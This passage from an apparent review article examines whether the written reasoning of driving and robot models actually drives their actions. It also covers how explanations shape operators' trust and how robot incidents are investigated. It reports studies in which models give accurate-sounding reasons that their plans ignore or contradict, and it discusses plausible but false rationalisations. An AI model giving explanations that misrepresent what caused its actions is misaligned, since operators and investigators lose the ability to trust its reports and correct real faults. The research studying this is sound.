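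The researchers chose scenes with hard braking, stops and sharp turns, where a car's past motion doesn't predict its next move well, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary traffic. GPT-4.1 was also less likely to invent things for DriveMind because its prompt listed what was in the scene, though it could still pick the wrong item on the list as the reason.

NVIDIA tries to keep hindsight out of the training data for its Alpamayo driving models. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) criticizes earlier datasets for citing causes that appear only later in the video, when the driver could not yet have reacted to them. Human annotators first watch only the two seconds before the decision and list what might influence it, such as a stopped car or a red light. Then they watch the next six seconds, identify what the driver did, and write a reason using only the items on their list, plus any relevant route or traffic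 rule. If nothing on the list explains the decision, they can mark the cause as unobserved instead of inventing one.

This procedure prevents only some hindsight. Annotators can't cite a pedestrian who stepped out after the car started to brake as the reason for braking. But they already know what the driver did when they choose among the possible causes that came earlier. For example, when a car slows with both a cyclist and a yellow light in view, an annotator may well name the light if the car then stops at the line, or the cyclist if it swings out to pass.

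Humans verified only about a tenth of the examples. A model such as GPT-5 labels the rest. The prompt instructs it to look for causes in the earlier video and to determine the decision from the later video and the car's path. The model then ranks the causes and keeps those it rates as direct influences on the decision it has already identified.

*WorkDrive* (2026), a newer labeling method for drives through roadworks, uses hindsight more explicitly. It draws a corridor around the path the car later took and marks the objects inside it as "on-path". A traffic cone that the driver steered around could fall outside this corridor even though it was the reason the driver steered.

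Knowing the outcome can also help a labeler. If a car stops at a red light, the light is a more likely cause than the cyclist, and a labeler who didn't know where the car stopped would have less reason to choose the light. But even perfect labels would only describe why people drove as they did. A network trained on them learns to write such reasons and to reproduce the drivers' paths, but this training doesn't require it to use the reasons to produce the paths.

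### Removing and replacing the text

Song and colleagues used DriveMind to test whether a trained model's plans depend on its reasoning. They trained several versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. The full version receives images from eight cameras and a short text with the car's current speed, its movements over the past three seconds and the next point on its route. It first writes its reasoning, which ends with a driving decision, and then the car's planned positions and speeds for the next three seconds.

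In the closed-loop test, a simulator drives the car along the model's plans while other road users repeat their recorded movements. Scores run from 0 to 100. A scene scores zero if the car leaves the road, fails to make progress or is at fault in a collision with another vehicle. Otherwise the score depends on things like speed, comfort and how close the car came to a collision.

| Version or change | Closed-loop score at three seconds |
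|---|---|
| Full version, with reasoning | 92.38 |
| No reasoning | 92.60 |
| No reasoning and no images | 92.54 |
| Reasoning and images, but no speed, past movements or route | 79.19 |
| Full version, with a contradictory decision swapped into its reasoning | 92.17 |
| Full version, with images of a contradictory scene swapped in | 92.27 |

Leaving out the reasoning made no real difference, and the model drove about as well without images too. Removing the speed, past movements and route lowered its score by 13 points.

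Swapping the decision is the most direct test of the text. The researchers let the full version write its reasoning, replaced the decision at the end with an incompatible one from another scene, and let the model continue to the plan. The score dropped by 0.21 points. It would probably have dropped much more if the plans had followed the new decisions, because many cars would have stopped or turned where they should have driven on. The rest of the reasoning was unchanged and may have had some influence, but the score provides no evidence that the stated decision controlled the plan.

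In other tests, the text and the plan contradicted each other. The researchers ran these tests on a version they had trained further by *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. They did not change the images but mirrored the sideways part of the car's past movements, so a car that had been moving left appeared to have been moving right. The plan changed direction, but the text still gave correct reasons for the original maneuver. The researchers found this contradiction in every case they inspected by hand.

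They also added a false sideways speed equal to a tenth of the car's real speed. The end of the planned path moved by 5.89 metres on average, about twice as far as the false speed alone would have carried the car. A planner should react somewhat to the car's reported speed, so this shift is weaker evidence than the contradictions. In one test, however, the car was waiting at a red light with pedestrians nearby. The text correctly stated that the car should stay where it was, but the plan had it swerve sideways. An investigator with that log would have an accurate description of the scene and a sensible decision, neither of which would explain the swerve.

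After the researchers added a reward for mentioning the traffic lights, signs and road users that mattered, the model mentioned more than 70% of them, but the false speed still moved its planned path by 5.77 metres.

### A test that a model can pass without seeing

A car's motion over the next three seconds is often a continuation of its motion over the last three, so a model can score well on this benchmark by extrapolating, much as the imitators in de Haan and colleagues' experiments did well on recordings by copying the previous action. Song and colleagues acknowledge this. If a model without images scores 92.54, the test can contain few situations where seeing the road matters, and reasoning about the road is unlikely to help much either. The model might still use its reasoning in situations that require it.

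This is a good objection to conclusions from the versions trained without reasoning. It is less convincing against the swapped decisions, since a plan that followed a wrong decision should have lost points even on an easy road. It also doesn't explain the mirrored movements, where the plan directly contradicted the text and the benchmark score wasn't involved.

The drop to 79.19 doesn't prove that the model was taking a shortcut, because a model that reasoned perfectly would also do worse without the route and the car's speed. Without a route, no driver could know whether to turn at the next junction, and it is hard to judge a car's speed from images of a single moment.

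On the hard scenes alone, which included turns and lane changes, the model without images scored 88.84 and the full version scored 88.56. Even these maneuvers were apparently predictable from the route and the car's recent motion.

The researchers found the same pattern in LLaVA-1.6 and in Omnidrive, a system trained specifically for driving. A model trained to write its reasoning first and then plan from it still depended on speed, past movements and route. They also gave the false-speed test to GPT-4o without any special training. It still described the scene correctly while its path followed the false speed, though the shift was smaller, at 2.55 metres.

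These models are old by current standards, and the researchers did not train any with more than about 7 billion parameters. All the tests were about driving, and a robot arm that has to choose between two cups gets less help from its past motion, so its reasoning could matter more. The DriveMind results are strong evidence that a model can write accurate reasoning and ignore it, but they don't establish how often newer models do so.

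### What faithful reasoning would require

Foutter and colleagues define faithful reasoning by what happens when someone overwrites part of the text. Their driving model writes a description of the scene (z₁), a justification (z₂) and a driving decision (z₃), and then outputs a path (a). Its observations, such as camera images and the car's speed, are o. The reasoning is faithful if, for any step k and any replacement text z′ₖ,

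p(a | do(zₖ = z′ₖ), o, z₁, …, zₖ₋₁) = E[p(a | z₃)]

The left side gives the probability of each path after someone replaces step k, an intervention written as "do". The right side gives the probability of each path if it depends only on the final decision, averaged over the decisions the model could reach from the replacement text. For example, if someone changes "keep lane" to "turn right", the car has to turn right, whatever the camera image shows. The swapped decisions in DriveMind are a rough version of this test, and the model appears to fail it.

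Taken literally, the definition is too strict for any usable car to meet. The words "turn right" don't give enough information to steer around a particular bend, so the network also needs the image to work out where the road goes. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is strong. A looser standard would suit incident reviews better. It would require the text to determine which maneuver the car makes, but the image may determine the exact path.

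Overwriting text is impractical as a training method, according to Foutter and colleagues, so they use five consistency checks instead:

- The description matches the scene.
- The justification follows from the description.
- The decision follows from the justification.
- The path carries out the decision.
- The path fits the justification.

Each of the five checks scores 1 or 0, and the overall result is the product of these scores, so a single failure makes it 0. The last check catches cases where the decision and the path agree but the stated justification implies a different decision.

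A faithful model would pass all five checks if the judge made no mistakes, but an unfaithful model can pass them too. Suppose a person is crossing the doorway when the lamp's reflection stops the delivery robot. The robot writes that a person is in the doorway, that it should give way, and that it will wait, and then it waits. The description is true, each step follows from the one before, and the action fits. But the reflection would have stopped the robot even if the doorway had been empty. Only an intervention, such as overwriting the decision or removing the person, could reveal that the text had no influence on the action.

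The researchers trained a small vision-language model called *Pinocchio* to apply the checks on a large scale. They then used its verdicts as a reward while training a driving model. They tested the driving model on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, although the training scenes came from the United States.

| Training of the driving model | Reasoning passes all five checks | Average path error |
|---|---|---|
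| Imitating examples only | 27.7% | 6.12 m |
| Then rewarding accurate paths | 43.4% | 4.17 m |
| Then rewarding accurate paths and Pinocchio's approval | 61.4% | 4.32 m |

Pinocchio's reward made the reasoning much more consistent and the paths slightly less accurate. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the consistency, and Pinocchio had learned from Gemini's grades, so part of the gain may come from fitting Gemini's particular judgments. However, on a sample of 100 texts, Gemini agreed with the majority of human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the check.

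The researchers came closer to a causal test by having Gemini add a hazard to the images in 66 of the German scenes, such as a fire, a falling cyclist or a vehicle driving the wrong way. A good response had to mention the hazard in the reasoning, react to it in the path, and connect the two. The model trained with Pinocchio did this in 7.6% of scenes (about five) and NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 in 4.6% (about three), too few to show that one model is better. In one scene with an added cyclist, Alpamayo wrote that it would yield but planned to steer without slowing down.

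The separate scores for text and path are more informative. For the model trained with Pinocchio, the path was appropriate to the hazard in 21 of the 66 scenes (31.8%), but the reasoning was appropriate in only 12 (18.2%). So in at least nine scenes, the car reacted to a hazard that its reasoning did not properly address, and something other than the stated reason must have changed the path. None of the models had trained on AI-generated images, which may partly explain the low scores.

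### Evidence that the text can matter

Other experiments suggest that reasoning text sometimes affects what a model does. Huang and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B six possible paths for a car and asked it to pick the one the driver had taken. They again used scenes where extrapolating past motion fails, and one of the wrong paths continued at the car's current velocity. The model chose correctly 28.1% of the time when it received the paths along with the scene and, with no extra training, 56.6% of the time when it had to write a driving decision before receiving them.

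The prompt for the second step told the model to treat its written decision as binding, so the decision probably did influence the choice, but the researchers did not test this by replacing the written decision with a different one. They then trained the model with a reward only for correct choices. Accuracy rose to 76.4%, but an AI judge's score for the quality of the reasoning rose only from 0.431 to 0.442 out of 1, so choices can evidently improve without much improvement in the reasoning.

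Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast ECoT*, tested the reasoning of a robot arm by cutting it short. Before each action, the arm's model writes a fixed series of steps, including the task, a plan, the next movement and the visible objects. The researchers forced it to act after only the first i steps, and compared that action, Aᵢ, with the action A that followed the full text:

AFᵢ = ‖Aᵢ − A‖₁

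This measure adds up the absolute differences between the numbers in the two actions. If the full text leads to a movement of 3 cm right and 1 cm down, and the shortened text to 1 cm right and 1 cm down, the result is 2. A larger result means the missing text changed the action more.

The result was surprisingly low when the model wrote no reasoning at all, meaning that the arm did much the same as it did with the full text. Duan and colleagues suggest that this is because the model was developed from one that acted without reasoning. Whatever the cause, this is a problem for the measure, because removing all of the text should have a large effect if its content guides the arm. Cutting the text partway may change the arm's behavior partly because a half-finished text is unlike anything in the model's training. Replacing "the cup on the left" with "the cup on the right" would better test whether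 the meaning matters.

Fast ECoT is designed mainly to save time. The original model took about five seconds per action in simulation. Fast ECoT cuts this to 2.2 seconds by producing the new reasoning and the action in parallel, using the reasoning from the previous timestep as input for both. Another version updates the reasoning in the background and takes 0.7 seconds. Both succeeded at more tasks than the original, so engineers have good reason to use them.

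Logs are harder to interpret when a model writes its reasoning in parallel with its actions or in the background. Reasoning written in parallel with an action can't have influenced it, even if both have the same time stamp. The action could only have drawn on earlier text. When the reasoning runs in the background, that text may be older still, and the action generally depended less on the reasoning by the researchers' measure. A reviewer would need a record of which text was in the model's input when it acted.

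*Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses cases where the written plan is right and the action is wrong. For example, a simulated robot arm writes that it needs to pick up the soup, then grasps the cream cheese. On one set of familiar tasks, the written plans were always correct, and most failures came from the movements. A reviewer who read the plan after such a failure would learn what the arm should have done but not why it did something else.

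Their method uses the plan to choose between movements while the robot is running:

1. The model writes the next step of its plan, such as picking up the soup.
2. It generates ten possible sequences of movements for that step.
3. A simulator predicts where each sequence would lead.
4. GPT-4o compares the predicted final image with the written step, and the robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

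On new combinations of familiar tasks, this approach raised success by up to 15% over earlier methods. With a different background and camera angle, the robot succeeded 45% of the time, over 17% better than the next-best method.

The written step affects what the robot does because the system uses it to select a movement. If the step had named the butter, GPT-4o should have rejected a sequence that picked up the soup. The text therefore records the goal used in that selection, but it doesn't explain why the model proposed grasping the cream cheese or chose one grip over another.

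Wu and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean that the outcome matches the plan. This is close to Foutter and colleagues' check that the path carries out the decision, and a robot could meet either standard without using the text at all. In Wu and colleagues' method, the selection step causally links the text to the robot's actions. The method worked in simulation, where the researchers could try out each sequence in a copy of the robot's surroundings. In a real kitchen, the robot would need a learned model or a detailed digital copy to predict outcomes, and GPT-4o can misjudge fine contact between a gripper and an object. The text would then still affect the robot's actions, but less reliably.

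### What NVIDIA claims for Alpamayo's reasoning

*Alpamayo-R1* presents visible reasoning as both an explanation and a working part of the driving system. The benefits it lists include human-readable reasons and the potential for safety checks during driving. In difficult cases, the model planned up to 12% more accurately than a version that output only a path. Reinforcement learning then improved the consistency between its reasoning and its actions by 37%.

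The gain in accuracy is good evidence that training with reasoning helps, but it doesn't show that the text on a particular drive caused a particular maneuver. Learning to write about stopped cars and red lights could make the network better at detecting them, and better detection could improve the path even if the text had no effect on it. The consistency result has the same limit as Foutter and colleagues' five checks.

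In Alpamayo, a separate component produces the path. It receives the network's internal results for the camera images and the car's recent motion as well as for the reasoning text, so the images and motion can affect the path without going through the text. This design is sensible because steering requires information about the road, but it means a reviewer can't tell from reading the text whether it decided the maneuver, contributed to it or had no effect.

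Foutter and colleagues compared Alpamayo's reasoning before and after reinforcement learning on 200 samples. An annotator judged whether the text had changed and whether it matched the scene, and the researchers measured whether the path had become more accurate. The paths often improved even when the text stayed the same or got worse. The researchers call the evidence for a link between text and path inconclusive, which seems right because they used only one annotator and didn't edit the text to see whether the path would change.

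Song and colleagues point out that the Alpamayo research measures performance but does not change the inputs or the text to test whether the reasoning causes the plan. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) tests the newer Alpamayo 1.5 in a way that could fill part of this gap. It tests whether the model can distinguish objects that are affecting the car from those that are merely visible, and separately measures the model's planned paths under interventions and counterfactuals.

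## How explanations change operators' trust

Operators read or hear an explanation, then decide how closely to watch the robot and which jobs to give it. They usually can't overwrite a model's reasoning or rerun its policy on an edited image to test an explanation. Many experiments have examined how explanations affect people, but most measure whether participants like the explanation or say they trust the robot, which is easier than measuring whether they rely on the robot in the right situations.

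### Relying on a robot in the right places

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) define trust as a person's belief that a system will help them achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Trust is *calibrated* when it matches what the system can do. An operator with calibrated trust relies on the robot only where it is competent.

Suppose a delivery robot almost never fails on carpet but gets stuck on one run in three across a polished lobby floor. An operator who lets it work alone on carpet and walks with it across the lobby has calibrated trust. Another operator does the reverse, perhaps because the lobby is wide and looks easy to cross. Both might rate their trust in the robot at 70 out of 100 on a questionnaire.

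*Over-reliance* means depending on a system when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting its help when it is right. An engineer could measure both from operators' behavior. Over-reliance would be the share of runs needing help that nobody was watching, and under-reliance would be the share of trouble-free runs that somebody supervised. An explanation can make people more satisfied, or make them like the robot more, without improving either figure.

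In *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) call confidence in a robot "justified trust" when the robot performs as people expect and gives them enough information to understand its behavior. They list convincing but unfaithful explanations from language models as a risk.

### What people reward in an explanation

In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) tested a newer version of the Frogger explainer, a network trained on 60 players' spoken explanations of more than 2,000 moves. They showed 128 people five short videos of moves in the game, each with three explanations: one from the network, one picked at random from the players' remarks, and one that three researchers had agreed was the players' best. Participants rated how humanlike each explanation was, how well it justified the move, how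 much it helped them understand the move, and how much confidence it inspired. The network's explanations scored well above the random ones on every measure, and below the best human ones.

Human players made the moves in the videos. There was no program whose decisions the explanations could match, so the ratings can't have measured faithfulness. Some participants said they asked themselves whether they would have given the same reasons.

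Another 65 people compared two styles of explanation. One version of the network received only the 7-by-7 block of squares around the frog. The other received the whole board and tended to generate longer explanations that seemed to show planning ahead. Forty-eight people had more confidence in the agent with the whole-board style, and 15 with the other. For a robot that had just made a mistake, 46 preferred the whole-board style and 17 the other.

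The researchers had also found that a program could learn to play Frogger well with input from only a small part of the board. If that program were making the moves, the more popular explanations could mention logs outside that part. One participant wanted the extra detail to "fix a problem within that reasoning" and avoid future mistakes, but the fix would then be based on reasons that had not produced the moves.

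A study of a robot guide dog has a closer link between the explanations and the robot's decisions. Young, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, had a four-legged robot lead 12 people along a hallway with chairs and pedestrians. Two participants were blind or visually impaired, and the other ten wore eye masks. A language model produced spoken comments of up to eight words, such as "Chair on left, moving right". Each participant walked two routes under three conditions:

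- The language model received only the detected obstacles and commented every three seconds.
- It received the obstacles and the planned route, and commented every three seconds.
- It received the same kinds of information, with a longer history of camera images, and commented every two seconds.

Satisfaction with the explanations averaged 3.30, 3.74 and 3.26 out of 5, respectively. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference between the two conditions with route information was significant. Trust was also higher with the slower comments (3.81) than with the faster ones (3.49), but this difference was not significant after correction. Adding the route may well have helped, but the faster comments also included the route and scored no better than comments without it.

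Satisfaction and trust were strongly correlated (r = 0.949). Young and colleagues conclude that better explanations are critical for increasing trust. The correlation only weakly supports this, because participants answered both questionnaires after the same walk, and anyone who enjoyed it might have given high marks throughout. A correlation this strong also suggests that the two questionnaires measured much the same opinion.

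Both blind participants said they trusted the robot more because its comments sounded definite, and one said it "wasn't guessing". However, in the two conditions with route information, the system sometimes announced turns that did not exist, and one sighted participant was less satisfied after noticing a mismatch. The robot also failed to detect walls and support beams, and some participants had minor collisions with them. Confident wording is a poor guide to when a blind person should rely on such a robot. The study did not measure whether participants relied on the robot more when it was right.

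The timing of an explanation also affects people's opinions. In *Reactive or Proactive?*, LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024) compared a system that explained a robot's failures after they happened with one that predicted problems and explained them in advance. People trusted the second system more and considered it more intelligent. An operator can also check an advance explanation by watching whether the predicted problem occurs, whereas checking a later explanation this way requires repeating the run.

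### Trust and prediction can come apart

In *A tale of two explanations*, Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019) measured people's stated trust in a robot and their ability to predict its actions. The robot opened medicine bottles with safety caps. It combined a planner, which had learned likely sequences of actions such as "push, twist, pull", with a network that predicted the next action from the forces on the gripper.

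The researchers divided 150 people into five groups. Everyone watched videos of the robot opening a bottle once and failing once. One group saw only the videos, and three groups also saw live displays of the planner's choices, the gripper forces, or both. The last group read a short summary after each video of why the robot had succeeded or failed. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the robot to open a medicine bottle. Finally, they watched a new attempt without explanation and repeatedly chose the robot's next action from eight options.

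| Explanation | Trust, compared with video only | Prediction, compared with video only |
|---|---|---|
| Live display of the planner | Higher | Better |
| Live display of gripper forces | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Both live displays | Higher | Better |
| Text summary afterwards | No significant difference | Better |

The text summary helped people predict what the robot would do without making them trust it significantly more. Measuring only trust would not have revealed this benefit. Edmonds and colleagues describe prediction accuracy as a second measure of trust, but someone who correctly predicts that the robot is about to make a useless twist has good reason to trust it less.

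The displays that raised trust were not always the ones that showed what mattered most for the task. For the bottle with a pinch cap, the robot did better using forces alone than using the planner alone, yet the force display did not significantly raise trust. The researchers suggest that the planner's display may have made the robot's decisions seem rational. All five groups watched the same robot succeed once and fail once, so the higher ratings came from the display, not from evidence of greater skill. The study did not compare the ratings with the robot's success rate, so it can't show which groups' trust was better calibrated.

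Questionnaires can also miss changes in trust. Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*, gave people supervising a robot a second task and used their behavior as an indicator of how much they trusted the robot. An explanation affected trust at first, but after several trials, people who had received one trusted the robot as much as those who had not. Participants' survey answers did not reflect these changes in behavior. The fading effect of the explanation suggests that experience can replace an initial explanation when a robot behaves much the same way each time. This may not hold for rare failures, since an operator may see hundreds of normal runs before the first one.

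### Why people like explanations that mention goals

In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025) studied which explanations people give and which they prefer. They asked 54 people to watch animations of a blue car in traffic and explain its behavior in several ways. In one scene, the car turns right and stops at a crossing. People could explain the stop by its purpose ("to let the pedestrians cross"), by what influenced the car ("pedestrians were waiting"), or by a change that would have made the car act differently ("if there had been no pedestrians, it would have driven on"). Another 382 people rated 986 of these explanations.

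Raters judged explanations that answered the questions about purposes and influences to be of higher quality than those that answered the questions about possible changes. The more an explanation seemed to mention the car's goals or intentions, the higher people rated its quality and the more they felt it helped them judge when to trust the car. No other measured feature predicted these ratings as well. Telling the people who wrote the explanations that the car drove itself made no difference. Even when asked only to describe what the car did, they used the language of purpose in 138 of 361 answers.

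The preference for goal-based explanations is sensible because one goal can predict behavior in many situations, whereas a list of past movements can't. Someone who knows that a car is heading for the station, for example, can expect it to take another route when a road is closed. People also routinely explain each other's behavior by goals, so these explanations are familiar and easy to understand.

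But the stated goal has to be correct, and both people and language models can usually supply a sensible one without any information about the policy. Methods that select explanations by human ratings will therefore tend to favor rationalizations. The car in the animations had no driving program for the explanations to describe, and Gyevnar and colleagues leave open whether explanations about goals help people predict what a real vehicle will do. They also warn that after an accident, a phrase like "the car wanted to avoid the pedestrian" could draw attention away from the car's designers.

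Explanations of what would have changed the car's behavior were less popular, but they are the easiest to test by intervention because they name the change to make. Their low ratings may partly reflect the instructions, which asked for changes that would alter the car's actions and did not directly ask for a reason. In earlier experiments with a much simpler program that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving, people found such explanations more satisfying than statements of the cause. These explanations also seem to help people predict what simple systems will do. The preference for explanations that cite goals may therefore be strongest for machines that move around and appear to make choices, which includes most robots.

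### When the stated cause is wrong

To learn how rationalizations affect operators, researchers would have to give some operators a plausible but false cause for a robot's behavior, then measure when they rely on the robot or how well they predict what it will do. A search found no robot study that had done this, though several come close.

In *Effects of Incoherence in Multimodal Explanations of Robot Failures*, Pramanick, Raggioli and colleagues (2024) showed 74 people videos of a humanoid robot failing at household tasks. In one, it couldn't turn on a TV because a book partly hid the remote control. The robot then gave a cause for the failure aloud, while a screen displayed its plan and a camera image labeled with the objects it had detected. The speech matched the screen in some versions and contradicted it in others. For example, the robot said it couldn't find the TV when the image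 showed it had detected one. In a third set, the screen neither supported nor contradicted the spoken cause.

The version of the explanation affected whether people considered it correct and sufficient. Most of the difference in perceived correctness came from explanations that contradicted the screen, which drew more "no" answers. Explanations that the screen neither supported nor contradicted drew slightly fewer "no" answers than one would expect if the version made no difference. The analysis is preliminary and does not directly compare the versions, but it suggests that people notice a false cause mainly when they have evidence against it. A good rationalization fits whatever the operator can see, so it would be harder to catch than these contradictions. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study also failed to spot false statements reliably.

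Another experiment, reported in *Who Should I Believe?* (Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues, 2025), measured participants' decisions. The 176 participants watched a video in which a home healthcare robot tells its user to take medication at 4 PM, although the user remembers 5 PM, and imagined being the user. When questioned, the robot repeated the time for half of the participants and gave the others a detailed explanation citing its system records, which mentioned an iPad and the family's shared account.

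Of the 166 people who chose one of the two times, 113 (68%) followed the robot. The explanation did not significantly change this (63% followed the robot with it and 73% without it), but it did change whom people blamed. Without the explanation, 50% thought the most likely reason was a mistake by the user, such as misremembering, and 5% thought someone else had changed the robot's information. With it, these figures were 22% and 35%. Some participants followed the robot even though they suspected a malfunction or interference by another person. An explanation can evidently change people's beliefs about a cause without changing what they do. The study did not establish which time was correct, so it can't show how many people were wrong to rely on the robot.

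Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) tested people's understanding in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* by simulating 30 robot failures, each with a single known cause, and asking participants to identify the cause and suggest a solution. Participants first did this without help. Some then received a handwritten explanation of each new failure. Explanations that combined the context of the failed action with the robot's earlier actions worked best, according to *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023). This design could be used to study rationalizations if some explanations named a plausible but wrong cause.

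The most direct figures on trust and over-reliance come from Srinivasan and Thomason's study of on-screen advice, which did not involve robots. People answered science questions, and medical doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. Each person decided 30 cases, both before and after seeing advice from a simulated AI system. When the doctors had reported high trust, they switched to 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses that differed from their own, compared with 40% otherwise.

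These results don't establish that a convincing false explanation could increase trust in a robot and so lead to over-reliance, though the worry is reasonable. The researchers did not assign trust levels at random, so something else may have affected both the doctors' trust and their decisions. They also told participants the right answer after every case, whereas a robot operator often never learns the true cause of a stop. An operator may also rely on the robot just by not intervening.

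The doorway robot would suit the missing experiment. All participants would watch it stop as a person walks by, well to one side. Half would then read that it stopped to let the person pass, and the other half that it mistook a reflection for an obstacle. Participants would predict whether it would stop in an empty corridor with the lamp on, and whether it would stop for the same person with the lamp off. Anyone who believed the first explanation should get both predictions wrong. The researchers could also ask participants which runs they would supervise, and compare their choices with the runs in which the robot needed help.

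### Whether a plausible story is good enough

Some researchers defend explanations that don't show how a robot actually decides. Ehsan and colleagues argue, as they did for their first Frogger explainer, that such explanations are quick and easy for non-experts to follow. They may also make people more comfortable with the system and more willing to use it.

Papagni and Koeszegi (2022), in *Challenges and solutions for trustworthy explainable robots*, make plausibility the main goal of explanations for non-experts. They argue that every explanation leaves something out, and that people trying to make sense of events look for a plausible story more than an accurate one. A precise explanation that users can't follow leaves them as confused as before. Papagni and Koeszegi want the user and the robot to reach a plausible explanation through conversation, in which the user can ask for more or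 object.

These are good arguments for simple explanations, but they don't justify naming a false cause. Papagni and Koeszegi assume that the robot has information the user lacks and shares some of it. In one of their examples, a library robot recommends a book and explains that it considered the customer's earlier requests and reviews by similar readers. If those data did produce the recommendation, the explanation is a simplified report. A language model that has only the corridor video doesn't have such information.

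The explanation "It stopped to let a person pass" might be good enough for a visitor at the doorway who only wants to know whether the robot has broken down. The building manager, however, has to decide when and where to use the robot. A manager who believes the explanation may schedule deliveries for the evening, when there are fewer people to stop for, and then find the robot stuck at the reflection in an empty corridor. The manager may also send it into busier corridors because it seems to give way to people. This could injure someone, because the stop was no evidence that the robot can detect people.

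A true explanation need not be longer or more technical. "It stopped to avoid an obstacle it detected 0.8 metres ahead" is easy to understand and gives a purpose, which people like. That purpose is accurate if the planner halts for detected obstacles. The manager can look at the spot, find nothing there, and begin to suspect that the floor caused a false detection.

Rationalizations are defensible when nobody will use them to predict or repair the robot, as in a game or a casual exchange with a passerby. But designers can't easily control who hears an explanation or what that person does next. For example, the passerby may repeat it to a manager. There is little reason for the robot to guess when it has a record of the cause, and when it doesn't, it needs only a few extra words to say that it is guessing.

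### What might keep trust calibrated

In Pramanick and colleagues' experiment, people most often doubted the stated cause in the versions that contained contradictions, which gives some support for showing evidence next to an explanation. But the evidence must come from the process that produced the behavior. The robot's own camera image, with a box labeled "obstacle" around the reflection, would show that the explanation was false, while a clip of the person walking past the doorway would make it more convincing.

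Stating uncertainty seems less dependable. Srinivasan and Thomason showed participants the AI's confidence with every answer, and in the doctors' task that confidence matched how often it was right. The doctors still accepted about a quarter of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high. Users may also dislike hedged wording, if the two blind participants who liked the guide dog's definite comments are typical.

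Adapting the advice to people's trust worked better. The researchers gave reasons supporting the AI's answer when trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved decision accuracy by up to 20%. Forcing people to pause also reduced over-reliance, though not under-reliance. A robot could similarly tell a trusting operator that it had stopped at the same doorway when nobody was there. Giving supporting reasons to a doubtful operator is riskier, because a rationalization could restore trust in a robot that doesn't deserve it. The method also relied on people reporting their trust after every case, and the researchers could not estimate trust accurately enough from behavior alone.

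Labeling an explanation as inferred is easy, but the search found no robot experiment that tested it. A label might make operators look for other causes, or they might ignore it, just as some people who suspected a fault in the healthcare robot still followed its advice. A specific label, such as "Inferred from the corridor video; no sensor data checked," would probably help more than a general warning that applies equally to every stop, such as "AI explanations may contain errors." The specific label lets the manager know what to check next.

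## What an explanation is worth in an incident review

An investigator can check an explanation more thoroughly than an operator can, because a review may last for weeks and the investigator can ask the manufacturer for records. An investigator's mistakes are also more serious. Parcels may arrive late if a building manager misunderstands why a delivery robot stopped, but an investigator who misunderstands why a robot hurt someone may leave the cause in place wherever the same robot is in use.

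### What an investigator has to establish

*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) adapts methods from aviation, railways and healthcare to robots that work among people. An investigation has to establish what happened, why, and what people can change to keep it from happening again.

Investigators can use *why-because analysis* to find out why an accident happened. They list the relevant events and conditions, including things that should have happened but didn't, and connect causes to effects in a diagram. They can check each connection by asking whether the effect would still have occurred without the supposed cause. An experimenter could test this by intervening on the cause, but investigators often can't repeat the accident and have to rely on existing evidence.

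In their fictional example, an elderly woman, Rose, falls from a chair while reaching for a high cupboard. A neighbor finds her on the floor some time later, and a paramedic sees her assistance robot, which should have raised an alarm, moving around aimlessly. The diagram separates two accidents, the fall and the missing alarm, and the robot had no part in the fall. The alarm failed mainly because the robot had lost its connection to a hub that also carried signals from the home's sensors and Rose's alarm bracelet. Rose had forgotten to put the bracelet on, but it wouldn't have worked anyway. Repeated cleaning with disinfectant had almost certainly damaged the robot's own sensors too.

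No single sentence from the robot could replace this diagram. "I did not call for help because I did not detect a fall" would be faithful, but it would cover only one connection and leave out the hub, the bracelet and the disinfectant.

A narrative from a language model can still help with each of the investigator's questions. A model can turn thousands of log entries into a timeline of what happened, and the investigator can check each line against the entry it came from. The narrative can also suggest causes to test. It can suggest ways to prevent a repeat too, but these depend on having identified the right cause. If an investigator wrongly accepts that the doorway robot stopped for a person, the obvious remedy is to keep people away from the doorway, but the robot will keep stopping at the lamp's reflection.

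Winfield and colleagues warn that witnesses can be unreliable, so investigators should ideally back up any causal claim in their testimony with forensic evidence. A language model's narrative needs at least as much support. A witness who is wrong about the cause may still have seen something nobody else did, whereas a model consulted afterwards has only its training and the material in its prompt. If that material is the robot's log, the investigator already has the evidence, and a narrative that agrees with the log doesn't corroborate it.

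### A flight recorder for robots

*The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder to continuously save sensor readings and relevant internal data. Winfield and Jirotka chose the word "ethical" because they consider it irresponsible to put a robot among people without such a recorder. Members of RoboTIPS, the research project that developed the recorder, compared it to a "built-in witness" in an article for the World Economic Forum (2022).

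Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, published a first draft of an open standard for the recorder. One record identifies the robot, its manufacturer and the person responsible for it, and another gives the number and dates of the stored entries. The rest of the memory holds the robot's operating data, and new entries overwrite the oldest when it is full. Each operating entry must have a time and a checksum, a code for detecting corrupted data. Everything else is optional:

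- motor commands and the positions the motors actually reached
- battery level and sensor readings
- sound clips and still images from the cameras
- text commands from users and the robot's replies
- a code for the robot's decision, with a reason if there is one

In the draft's example, a wheeled robot turns left to avoid something on its right, and the entry contains decision code 0020 with the reason "obstacle detected".

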